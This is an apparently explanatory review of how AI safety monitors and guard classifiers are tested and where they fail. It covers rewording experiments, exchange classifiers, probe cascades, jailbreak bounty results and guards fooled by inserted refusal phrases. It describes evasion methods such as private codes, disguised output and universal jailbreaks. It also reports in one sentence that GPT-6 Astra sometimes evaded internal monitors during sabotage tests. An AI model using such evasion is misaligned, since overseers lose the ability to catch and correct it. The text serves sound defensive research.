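Demirkiran and Ernstberger checked their rewordings the most. They considered a rewording acceptable only if a competent assistant would take the same actions as for the original, on the same objects and with the same permissions. Two language models checked the 522 rewordings and translations in the main set, one accepting 521 and the other 516, and a person then read every one. For Swahili and Amharic, which nobody on the team could read, they relied on the models and on translations back into English.

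Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write the paraphrases and to check them. On a public set of sentence pairs, human raters judged only 64% of the pairs that the model accepted to be close enough in meaning. A much stricter setting raised that to 92%, but rejected more than nine in ten genuine paraphrases. It's unclear from the paper which setting produced the flip rates. The checks probably worked better on the actual paraphrases than on the public set, where only about a quarter of all pairs were equivalent. But some changes in meaning still got through. In one of the paper's examples, the paraphrase of a hateful statement added a caring-sounding reason, and the safety score rose from 0.26 to 0.87.

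Mishra and colleagues kept each original request's label after rewording. For 236 harmless requests with alarming words added, a language model checked that the underlying request hadn't changed and was still harmless. The researchers read ten of the pairs themselves and found about two weak ones.

A strict check makes a changed verdict easier to interpret, but it may reject the changes that make harmful text hard to catch. For example, asking what people generally say when they can't make it to a dinner is slightly different from asking for help getting out of one, even if the same answer would do for both. Karne's checks on indirect requests allowed the aim to become less obvious as long as the underlying request stayed the same.

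A single word can change both how a request sounds and what it means. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) gave six chat models 75 ordinary requests for film and television recommendations, with a note that the user was a teenager. Depending on the model, an automatic judge marked between 33% and 95% of the answers as unsuitable, for example because they recommended something with an adult rating.

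The researchers next replaced a phrase in each request, usually an adjective such as "popular", with the word "explicit" or "naughty". The share of unsuitable answers fell by 15 to 57 percentage points in five of the six models, although the fall for Claude Haiku 4.5 was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In the sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 33% to more than 90%.

A request for an explicit film is different from a request for a popular one, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the new word may have changed the meaning. The results therefore don't show that most of the models needed an alarming word before they took the user's age into account. Gemini may have taken "explicit" as a description of what the user wanted. Closer analysis found that two other models improved largely by refusing more often, and the judge always counted refusals as suitable. A model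 could therefore score better by refusing explicit requests from everyone, whatever their age.

Misra and colleagues also swapped the activations for the changed word inside two of the models. Swapping them in the early layers affected the answers, but by the middle layers it no longer did. They suggest that the models' safety behaviour depends partly on associations with particular words. However, swapping a word's activations early on is almost the same as changing the word in the request, so this result adds little to the first experiment.

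The answers to the original requests avoid the problem of changed meaning. Nothing in the requests sounded dangerous, and the models had a note that the user was a teenager, yet five of the six gave unsuitable recommendations more than half the time. These results measure the models' answers, not a monitor's verdicts, but a monitor that read only the requests would also have found no alarming words to flag.

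## Judging an answer alone or together with its question

Most of the monitors in the rewording tests judged requests. An output classifier judges the model's answer instead, and some answers can't be recognized as hazardous without the request. In the earlier example, friends agreed to call a surprise party "the dentist appointment", and one of them asked a chatbot for a reminder. Someone with a real appointment could get the same reminder.

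As with the message about keeping chats secret, a classifier that reads only the reminder has to give it the same score in both cases. It can learn at most how often such a message is about a party. If that happens one time in ten thousand, the correct score is one in ten thousand, and no usable threshold would flag the reminder.

The same problem can arise without any code. "Yes" is a harmless answer to most questions but a dangerous one to "Should I throw water on burning oil?" *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) makes the same point about a reply that only promises a recipe.

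### What the request and the answer each reveal

Judging the request alone isn't enough either, because the model may refuse it. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, sent 6,000 prompts to seven open models. About half of the prompts were labeled "malicious" in their source datasets, but an automatic judge found only 3.7% of the 41,944 answers harmful. Of the 509 prompts that got a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 got one from all seven.

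The gap between half and 3.7% is partly a matter of definition, because many of the "malicious" prompts were prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions and may not ask for anything dangerous. Still, seeing the answer clearly helped classifiers. The researchers scored them by precision averaged over all thresholds, where random guessing would get about 0.04. WildGuard, used as released, scored 0.04 on the request alone and 0.62 when it also had the answer. Llama Guard 3, retrained on these data, scored 0.05 on the request alone and 0.89 with the answer. The retraining had always included the answers, so a guard trained on requests alone might have done better than 0.05.

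With only the first 30% of an answer, the five retrained classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their scores on the whole answer, probably because the opening usually shows whether the model is going to comply. The opening may not be enough when an answer starts harmlessly and becomes dangerous later.

An answer can also be worse than its request. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people separately rate the severity of 1,250 requests and the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. In 40 cases the answer was more severe, and in 32 of those the request had been rated completely safe. An operator who reviewed only the answers to requests with some sign of harm would have missed those 32 of the 141 harmful answers. None of the 32 was in the most severe category. The researchers had switched off content filtering, so these rates don't describe a normal service.

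Hu and colleagues also found answers harder to grade automatically than requests. GPT-5 caught 92% of the requests labeled harmful but only 48% of the answers labeled harmful. It also raised many false alarms. The most common causes of error on answers were educational explanations and alarming words in harmless text.

### The 2025 design: two separate classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used an input classifier and an output classifier that read the answer without the request. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution" listing permitted kinds of content, such as school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. They then had a language model generate requests and answers of each kind as training examples.

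Sharma and colleagues anticipated that some answers would be unreadable on their own. They trained the input classifier to block any request that tried to set up a code or make the answer impossible to understand without the request. In the party example, the input classifier would have to block the friends' agreement about the dentist, because the output classifier could not detect the problem later. But people also invent nicknames and write riddles for innocent reasons, so blocking every code would cause false alarms.

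The design did well at first. People were invited to attack the prototype for rewards of up to $15,000, and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused many harmless requests, but a later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

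Further testing found weaknesses, including attacks that produced answers that looked harmless on their own. Some of these answers could not be interpreted without the request. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* attributes part of the weakness to judging requests and answers separately when the attackers had linked them.

### How an exchange classifier works

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both sides. It works in four steps:

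1. The classifier reads the request and can block it before the model answers.
2. The model begins its answer, which arrives a few tokens at a time.
3. After each batch of tokens, the classifier scores the answer so far, with the request in front of it.
4. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer.

The system stores its earlier computations, so the classifier doesn't have to process the request again for every batch.

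To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues invited testers to look for universal jailbreaks on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious failure of the system if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The table also includes two later systems that were built to use less computation.

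| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | Cost compared with separate classifiers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

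The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the older, separate classifiers. Testers also took longer to find attacks that worked on all eight questions. They found four such attacks against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

These numbers are small, however. Even if the two systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time, given its share of the queries. The 100-hour figure comes from a single attack.

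The improvement may also have come from using a larger model. The older system's output classifier was a small internal model, while the exchange classifier used the larger Claude Haiku 3.5 to read answers, which is why it cost 50% more. Because the test changed both the size of the model and whether it was given the request, it can't separate their effects. A fairer test would give the larger model the same answers with and without their requests. The two systems were also protecting different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues don't think this mattered much.

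When an answer depends on a private code, even a larger model couldn't tell the party from the dentist without reading the request, so the case for reading it doesn't depend on these numbers. The red-teaming doesn't show how much such answers contributed to the 13 failures.

### Making it cheaper

In a two-stage cascade, a larger classifier checks only what a smaller one has flagged. The first stage can have a low threshold because its flags don't block the user. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

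The drawback is that the second stage never reads what the first one lets through:

$$\text{recall of the cascade} = \text{share of hazards passed on} \times \text{second stage's recall on those}$$

If the first stage sends only 60% of harmlessly worded hazards to the second, the cascade can't catch more than 60% of them, however good the second stage is. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to send on the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's own red-teaming. That protects against disguises like those testers had already found, but new disguises might score lower.

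The final system uses an activation probe as its first stage. A probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model, so running the probe on all traffic takes very little computation.

Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless sentence, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would treat the sentence as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push its score towards 50%. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave each position $t$ in the answer a weight:

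$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score at that position, averaged over 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. Low-scoring positions get very little weight, so the probe can rate the shared opening as harmless with little penalty. A high score in a harmless answer gets a large weight and is penalized heavily.

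When the probe sends an exchange on, the system combines its score with the second classifier's, giving the probe 55% of the weight. In a test on about 7,000 attack attempts, a probe and a classifier together did better than either alone at the same false positive rate. Karne found almost no benefit from combining monitors, but those monitors read only the request and were trained very differently. The probe and classifier here also read the answer and learned from the same kind of examples, and their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting on the test data itself, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, though equal weights worked nearly as well.

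The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original's 0.38%. The drop is smaller when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073% in the table. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The large gain was in compute, which fell by a factor of about 40 from the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4.

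### How much the red-teaming proves

The final system had the lowest failure rate in the table, at one in 198,000 queries, but one failure is too few to show that it is stronger than the other two systems that read whole exchanges. At the exchange classifier's failure rate, testers would have found about 1.8 failures in the same number of queries. Anthropic also changed the test for the two cascades, replacing four of the eight questions and giving testers sample questions with marking schemes, which should have made the testers more effective.

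None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether testers in a bounty programme find a successful attack therefore depends partly on who takes part.

Automated attackers have since become much better. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company compared its automated red-teaming system with people who had attacked three generations of its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The automated system matched or beat the best human result on all eight questions for each generation. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes had run for weeks or months. The roadmap doesn't describe the attacks, so it's unknown how many relied on harmless wording. But the time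 a human tester needs to break a classifier is now a poor guide to how long it would withstand attack.

### Disguise makes the answers worse

An attacker who gets a disguised answer past a classifier may still get a wrong answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. It got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one attack that used disguised output, and 32.3% under another. Guessing among the four choices would get 25%, so the first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 85%.

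That matters because Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about people without expertise, who need reliable answers to many questions and can't check them. A model that is often wrong is much less useful to such a person. But an expert could correct some of the mistakes and would need less help.

One of the two attacks reduced the model's accuracy far less than the other, so Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that reduce it even less. Neither attack used a disguise that only the request can explain, such as a private code, so the test doesn't measure how much accuracy the model would lose with one. Opus 4 is also an old model by now, and a more capable one might lose less accuracy with a disguise.

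### Having the request and using it

A guard can read a whole conversation and still misjudge it. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) includes a test with 60 pairs of conversations in Chinese and English. Both conversations in a pair end with the same message, but the earlier messages show the speaker reporting or opposing a harmful view in one, and endorsing it or recruiting for it in the other. A classifier that reads only the last message can't get both right. But even when the classifiers read the full conversations, they got both right in at most two of the 60 pairs (3.3%), and they flagged between 55% and 72% of the harmless conversations. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, without an independent check, so this is weak evidence about guards in general, but it shows that adding context doesn't guarantee any benefit.

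Lenin and colleagues ran into the opposite problem. Their guard reads the request and scores the answer as it arrives, but the first version based its scores mostly on the request. They tested it on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, and it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Flipping a coin for each answer would have got both right in about 25%. The lower score suggests the guard usually gave both answers the same verdict.

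This is because 97.8% of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard could usually classify them without the rest of the text. Lenin and colleagues then trained it on 106,043 more answers. About half were unsafe, and about half of those started harmlessly and became harmful later. The researchers averaged the resulting model with the original. On six public test sets, the average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%.

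Lenin and colleagues' guard also handles short answers differently from Anthropic's probe. It stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. They wanted a rule that could act on a harmful answer of one to three tokens, such as "Yes" in the burning oil example. Rules that average over a long stretch often do well on public tests because those tests contain few such answers. However, a single token scored too high can stop a harmless answer, which Anthropic's averaging was meant to prevent.

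Another option is to have the model that wrote the answer assess it. If the model had to work out what the friends meant to help them, it already has the information that an outside monitor might overlook. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction telling Claude to assess the conversation's safety. With a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those with high priority for review. These figures don't count hazards that the stronger classifier missed, so the true recall could be lower. Because the assessment comes after the answer, it is more useful for finding misuse than for stopping the first harmful reply.

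### When a refusal phrase looks like safety

Reassuring words in an answer can mislead a guard just as alarming ones can. An answer can contain both a polite refusal and harmful instructions, and the refusal doesn't make the instructions safer. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals mislead guards by adding an ordinary refusal phrase to answers that people had labelled harmful and leaving everything else unchanged.

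The table covers 282 harmful answers, with the phrase in one fixed position. The third column shows the share of all 282 that a guard had caught but then missed with at least one of three phrases. The last column shows this share after a repair to the guard.

| Guard | Harmful answers caught | Lost after a refusal phrase | Lost after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 67% | 38% | 3% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74% | 22% | 12% |
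| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64% | 18% | 0.4% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 76% | 16% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 77% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81% | 6% | 0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71% | 6% | not tested |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | 65% | 5% | not tested |

With refusals added, WildGuard missed more than half of the answers it had originally caught. Adding neutral sentences instead made it miss fewer than 1%, so extra text alone wasn't the cause. For the two Nemotron guards, neutral sentences had almost as much effect as refusals, so their small losses are weak evidence of any effect specific to refusals.

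Feng and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Developers often get harmless answers from models that refuse dangerous requests, and harmful answers from models without safety training. In WildGuard's training data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "harmless", as were 99.4% of those in GuardReasoner's. A guard trained on such data can learn to treat every refusal as safe, without learning that a refusal can also be harmful.

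The Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis 2, a dataset that includes 5,200 additional safe answers, such as ones that explain a danger or suggest an alternative. Their better results fit the explanation, but the guards also differ in other ways, and the training data for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard isn't public. Smaller guards generally did worse than larger ones from the same family.

When a phrase changed a guard's harm verdict, the guard had not always misclassified the whole answer as a refusal. Feng and colleagues checked this with the five guards that also label whether an answer is a refusal. The refusal label changed in only 19% to 66% of the cases where the harm verdict changed. Often, then, a guard still classified the answer as complying with the request, but no longer as harmful.

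Feng and colleagues repaired each guard by searching for the internal components that produced the error and switching them off, without retraining the guard. This removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they had considered. Across the seven repaired guards, average losses fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The repair also worked on other datasets and, for the most part, when the phrase was in a different place. The repaired guards caught 77% of harmful answers on average, up from 72%, but their average F1 score hardly changed, so a larger share of their flags must have been false alarms.

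## What developers report about monitors in use

The largest AI companies build their own monitors and publish some results, mostly in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models). A few outside evaluators have also tested these systems before release.

### A monitor can hide a gap in the model

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards shortly before the model's release in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One benchmark consisted of requests for help evading biological security screening. An early version with its system-level classifiers switched off rarely refused these requests, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that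 refused every time.

Every version with the full safeguards refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the problem. Until OpenAI fixed the model, the classifiers were the only reliable defence against such requests. If a softly worded request had got past them, the model would probably have answered it. This is why Karne measured recall separately on requests the model answers. SecureBio's finding shows that the size of that group can change between versions of a model.

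### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor for biological hazards that the company still uses in a modified form. The first stage is a fast classifier that detects only whether a text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model checks the text against a written policy to determine whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final answer.

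The policy has three main categories. The first is help with making weapons. The second, "high risk dual use", is practical help with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating agents, which could be used for medicine as well as weapons. The third is general scientific explanation, which the monitor allows.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by September 2026 the cascade also covered cybersecurity, and its first stage included classifiers that read the model's activations. A flag from any first-stage classifier sends the text to the second stage. In higher-risk uses, a suspicious pattern in the activations also pauses the answer while another check tests whether the content is harmful. The answer then resumes or stops permanently.

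The table combines the 2025 results for each stage with results for the whole cascade from OpenAI's mid-2026 system card for GPT-5.6. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| What OpenAI tested | What it had to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, 2025 | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Second stage, 2025 | Hazardous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Whole cascade, 2026 | Hazardous biology | 94.8% | not given |
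| Whole cascade, 2026 | Hazardous cybersecurity | 80.6% | not given |

The rows come from different test sets, so the rise from 83.8% to 94.8% doesn't show that the monitor improved.

For the first stage, OpenAI chose a threshold that gave at least 95% recall on text that resembled real traffic. The labels were "synthetic", which presumably means that a model assigned them. If that model failed to label a harmless-sounding biology text as biology, the classifier could have missed the text too without lowering its measured recall.

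The test set for the second stage was deliberately difficult, and biology experts labelled it by hand. It included attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. Recall might therefore be higher than 83.8% on ordinary hazardous requests, but it could be lower on new disguises, because OpenAI already knew about the missed attacks when it prepared the new version.

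Precision is even harder to apply to real traffic because OpenAI doesn't say what share of the test items were hazardous. If half were hazardous, a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% would mean the monitor flagged about 46% of the acceptable items. Those items were unusually hard to classify, so the rate for everyday biology questions should be much lower.

For the 2026 tests, OpenAI combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and artificial examples of behaviour it had not seen in use. Experts checked them. Recall for biology was 87.7% on requests and 89.7% on answers. For cybersecurity, it was 74.9% on requests and 79.8% on answers.

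In each field, the overall recall is higher than the recall for requests or answers alone, so it presumably counts a conversation as caught if the monitor flagged either side. If misses on requests and answers were unrelated, the system would miss only about 1.3% of the biology cases and 5.1% of the cybersecurity cases, but it missed 5.2% and 19.4%. In cybersecurity, checking requests as well as answers raised recall by less than one percentage point. Most conversations that got past one check apparently also got past the other.

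### Does flagging a whole subject make wording matter less?

A topical classifier flags text by subject, so it doesn't need to detect bad intent or an alarming tone. Suppose a chatbot must not help anyone plan a surprise party, and its first-stage classifier flags everything about parties. The classifier should catch "What do people usually do for a friend's fortieth?" as easily as an open request for help with a secret party, because both are about parties.

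A private code changes a message's apparent subject, so the first stage would classify the reminder about the dentist appointment as dentistry and not pass it to the second stage. A classifier that reads activations might do better if the model had decoded the friends' meaning, but OpenAI has not published a test of this. In Karne's experiment, activation monitors were no better than most text guards at catching requests whose aim was only implied.

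Even when the first stage works, the second must still distinguish hazardous questions from acceptable ones on the same subject, and wording could affect that decision. OpenAI describes its second stage as a specially trained model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. In Karne's test, the public gpt-oss-safeguard flagged fewer indirect requests than blunt ones. OpenAI's in-product version has extra training and a narrower policy, so indirect wording could affect it less.

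Subject flagging also covers only the subjects someone chose in advance. It would miss advice to put water on burning oil, which concerns neither biology nor cybersecurity. Adding "cooking" to the list would send an enormous number of harmless recipes to the second stage.

Flagging by subject therefore seems likely to help with indirect requests about known dangers, but to help little with coded text and not at all with everyday hazards outside the chosen subjects. The published recall figures can't confirm this because they don't separate plainly worded cases from harmlessly worded ones.

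### What legitimate researchers lose

The second stage of OpenAI's monitor can block an answer. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision at this stage to catch more hazards, so the system will sometimes block safe uses. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety reported 25 cases in which the 2025 system seemed too cautious in a safe conversation about biology.

A more recent test gives rates. SecureBio tried GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, using requests that it had divided into ones a system should refuse and ones it should answer. OpenAI reports these results:

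| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

The newer system let through about half as many harmful requests but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. The figures combine refusals by the model with blocks by the monitor, so they don't show which became stricter. Answers counted as failures to refuse can also differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

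A monitor can hinder legitimate research even without false alarms. OpenAI's high-risk category can include work on vaccines and other treatments, so a monitor that followed the policy perfectly could still block a vaccine researcher's question. The test may count that as a correct flag.

OpenAI's remedy is to check who the user is. Vetted life-science organizations can apply for access to some of the restricted help, but the monitor still blocks help with weapons. Vetting gives OpenAI information that no classifier could get from the wording of a question, but it doesn't help researchers whose employers don't qualify or haven't applied.

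Cybersecurity defenders often write a small demonstration attack to find out whether a flaw in their software is serious. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for approved defenders.

Anthropic also gives different users different access. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use.

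A false alarm does less harm if a weaker model answers instead, as with Fable 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that users should compare this arrangement with having only the weaker model, since Anthropic was never going to offer everyone the unrestricted one. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't help people who work mainly in a restricted field. thezvi rarely triggered the classifiers but couldn't ask Fable about its own system card, probably because the card discusses biological and cyber risks at length. If so, the subject matter caused a false alarm.

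### Several turns, one weakness

A recall of 80.6% sounds low for a system meant to prevent serious cyberattacks. OpenAI argues that a single miss matters less than it seems, because an attacker would need dozens or hundreds of successful turns. If each turn had an independent chance $r$ of being caught, the chance of getting $n$ hazardous turns past the monitor would be

$$(1-r)^n$$

With $r = 0.806$, five turns in a row would get through about once in 3,600 attempts.

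The chances are not independent, however, because a phrasing that works once will often work again. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing that OpenAI reports. Some worked for long tasks from start to finish, and many took only hours to develop. The institute had help that a real attacker wouldn't have, including the exact policy and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

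OpenAI's automated search found another universal jailbreak and tested it on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the disguises Anthropic tested on science questions. With the safeguards on, the success rate under the jailbreak was 10.0%, and further changes reduced it to zero. The drop from 83.0% to 10.0% is good evidence that the monitor was stopping harmful work. The later drop to zero is weaker evidence of protection against new attacks, because OpenAI made those changes after studying this one.

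Four private testing companies found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the companies' attempts relied on harmless wording.

The argument about repeated turns also doesn't apply when a single answer can cause harm. For example, a person who follows one piece of bad advice about burning oil can be hurt straight away.

### When traffic differs from the training data

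Monitors can also miss hazards when nobody is trying to evade them. In work on probes for Gemini, published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google found that existing kinds of probe often failed when inputs were much longer than those in their training data. New probe designs helped with length, but the researchers also needed more varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns. They got the best balance of accuracy and cost by combining a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier.

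Those tests concerned cyberattacks, and length is a different problem from wording. But harmless wording can also make real traffic differ from the training data, and a better probe design may not be enough if the training examples all sound dangerous. Changing the underlying model creates another mismatch. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between them, so results for one model's classifier may not apply to the next.

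### Monitoring the model's own behaviour

Developers also monitor for misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against the wishes of its user or developer, for instance by deleting files without being asked. This is a different task from catching a user's hazardous request, and one kind of monitor may work better than the other.

OpenAI's misalignment monitor reads GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning and actions as well as the conversation. It runs at the same time as the agent and can pause or end a conversation, but the agent may do harm before the monitor reacts. When told to avoid detection in tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

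METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's account of its misalignment risk in October 2026. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence had suggested. The review concerned misaligned behaviour, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's biological classifiers miss harmlessly worded requests.

### What company figures leave out

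A developer can't count the hazards its monitor misses in real traffic unless it has another way to find them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes one attempt to estimate how often a model breaks its rules. OpenAI took conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's answers would comply with the harassment policy, or about 466 violations per million.

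That estimate covers the model without its monitors, and OpenAI expected fewer violations to reach users. It also depends on the automatic labels. If the labelling system misses a harmful answer because it sounds harmless, the answer counts as safe, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

OpenAI built its difficult test sets from cases that its existing models handled badly, so it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The rates are useful for comparing models on the same cases, but policies, graders and test data change over time, and OpenAI advises against comparing most scores across system cards.

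The test sets for its monitors are also private. This makes sense, because publishing harmless-sounding requests that had got past a monitor would help attackers. But outsiders then can't tell how many of the hazardous examples contained obvious warning words, so they can't judge from a recall of 94.8% how well a monitor catches hazardous examples without such words.

Outside evaluators can bring their own private questions, but they don't always test the monitor. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biological filters so that SecureBio could study the model's dangerous abilities more thoroughly. The results therefore show what the model knows without showing what the filters would have caught.

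OpenAI's closest tests of harmless wording use conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intention. GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than earlier models. OpenAI also ran the conversations with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several of a user's conversations. OpenAI graded the model's replies, so the results don't show a monitor's recall, and the tests include no matched conversations in which the same user states the intention openly.

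## Training classifiers to look past wording

If a guard relies too much on wording, its developer can retrain it on examples whose wording doesn't indicate whether they are hazardous. This can work well, but the guard can also learn to rely on another unreliable cue instead.

A guard model learns from labelled examples, and it may use anything that separates the labels, including a writing style that appears under only one label and has nothing to do with harm. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose a developer collects dangerous kitchen tips from a forum whose members end every sentence with an exclamation mark, and safe tips from a cookbook that never uses one. A guard could label all the examples correctly just by looking for exclamation marks. In use, it would miss dangerous advice about burning oil that ended with a full stop, and it would flag a cake recipe that ended with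 "Enjoy!"

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, describes an early design in which the developers translated only their harmful training examples into other languages. The classifier learned to treat text in non-Latin scripts as probably unsafe, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. To correct this, the developers also translated harmless examples.

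### Retraining a guard on three wordings

After testing monitors on requests in three wordings, Karne used the same requests to retrain Qwen3Guard. The training set contained 450 of the 647 requests and the test set contained the other 197, so no test request appeared in training in any wording. Karne trained each version of the guard three times and averaged the results. Each version had its own threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts.

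The table gives recall on the 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answers, followed by two measures of false alarms.

| Training data | Indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guard as released) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
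| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

More training on the original requests helped somewhat, but adding the other two wordings helped far more. The guard then caught nearly all the indirect requests, but it also flagged 16% of harmless prompts that Karne had reworded to be indirect, compared with 0.7% of the same prompts in their original wording. Almost all the indirect text in its training data was labeled "unsafe", so the guard had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. It may also have learned the style of the language model that wrote the rewordings, which would produce the same false alarms.

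Karne then replaced the ordinary harmless training prompts with 450 harmless requests, each in the same three wordings. Indirect wording now appeared under both labels, so it no longer predicted the label. False alarms on harmless indirect prompts fell to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern, with larger changes. Training on the harmful requests in three wordings raised its recall on the indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but the trained model also flagged 38% of the harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless requests in three wordings to the training data reduced these false positives to 1.3% and recall to 91%.

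### Over-flagging, and why OR-Bench made things worse

Retraining also made Qwen3Guard more likely to flag harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a process. As released, it flagged almost none of the questions of this kind in XSTest, but every retrained version in the table flagged more than 9%. Karne attributes the increase to training on harmful requests, however they were worded, because alarming words appeared in the harmful examples and almost never in the harmless ones. The increase did not show up on ordinary prompts, where the threshold kept each version's flag rate at about 1%.

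The usual remedy for over-flagging is to add hard negatives, and Karne took 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, another public collection for measuring the problem. Karne describes OR-Bench prompts as harmless requests that approach a harmful subject indirectly, whereas XSTest's questions are plainly worded. A guard can do well on one collection and badly on the other. A developer who trains on either collection can no longer use it as an independent test.

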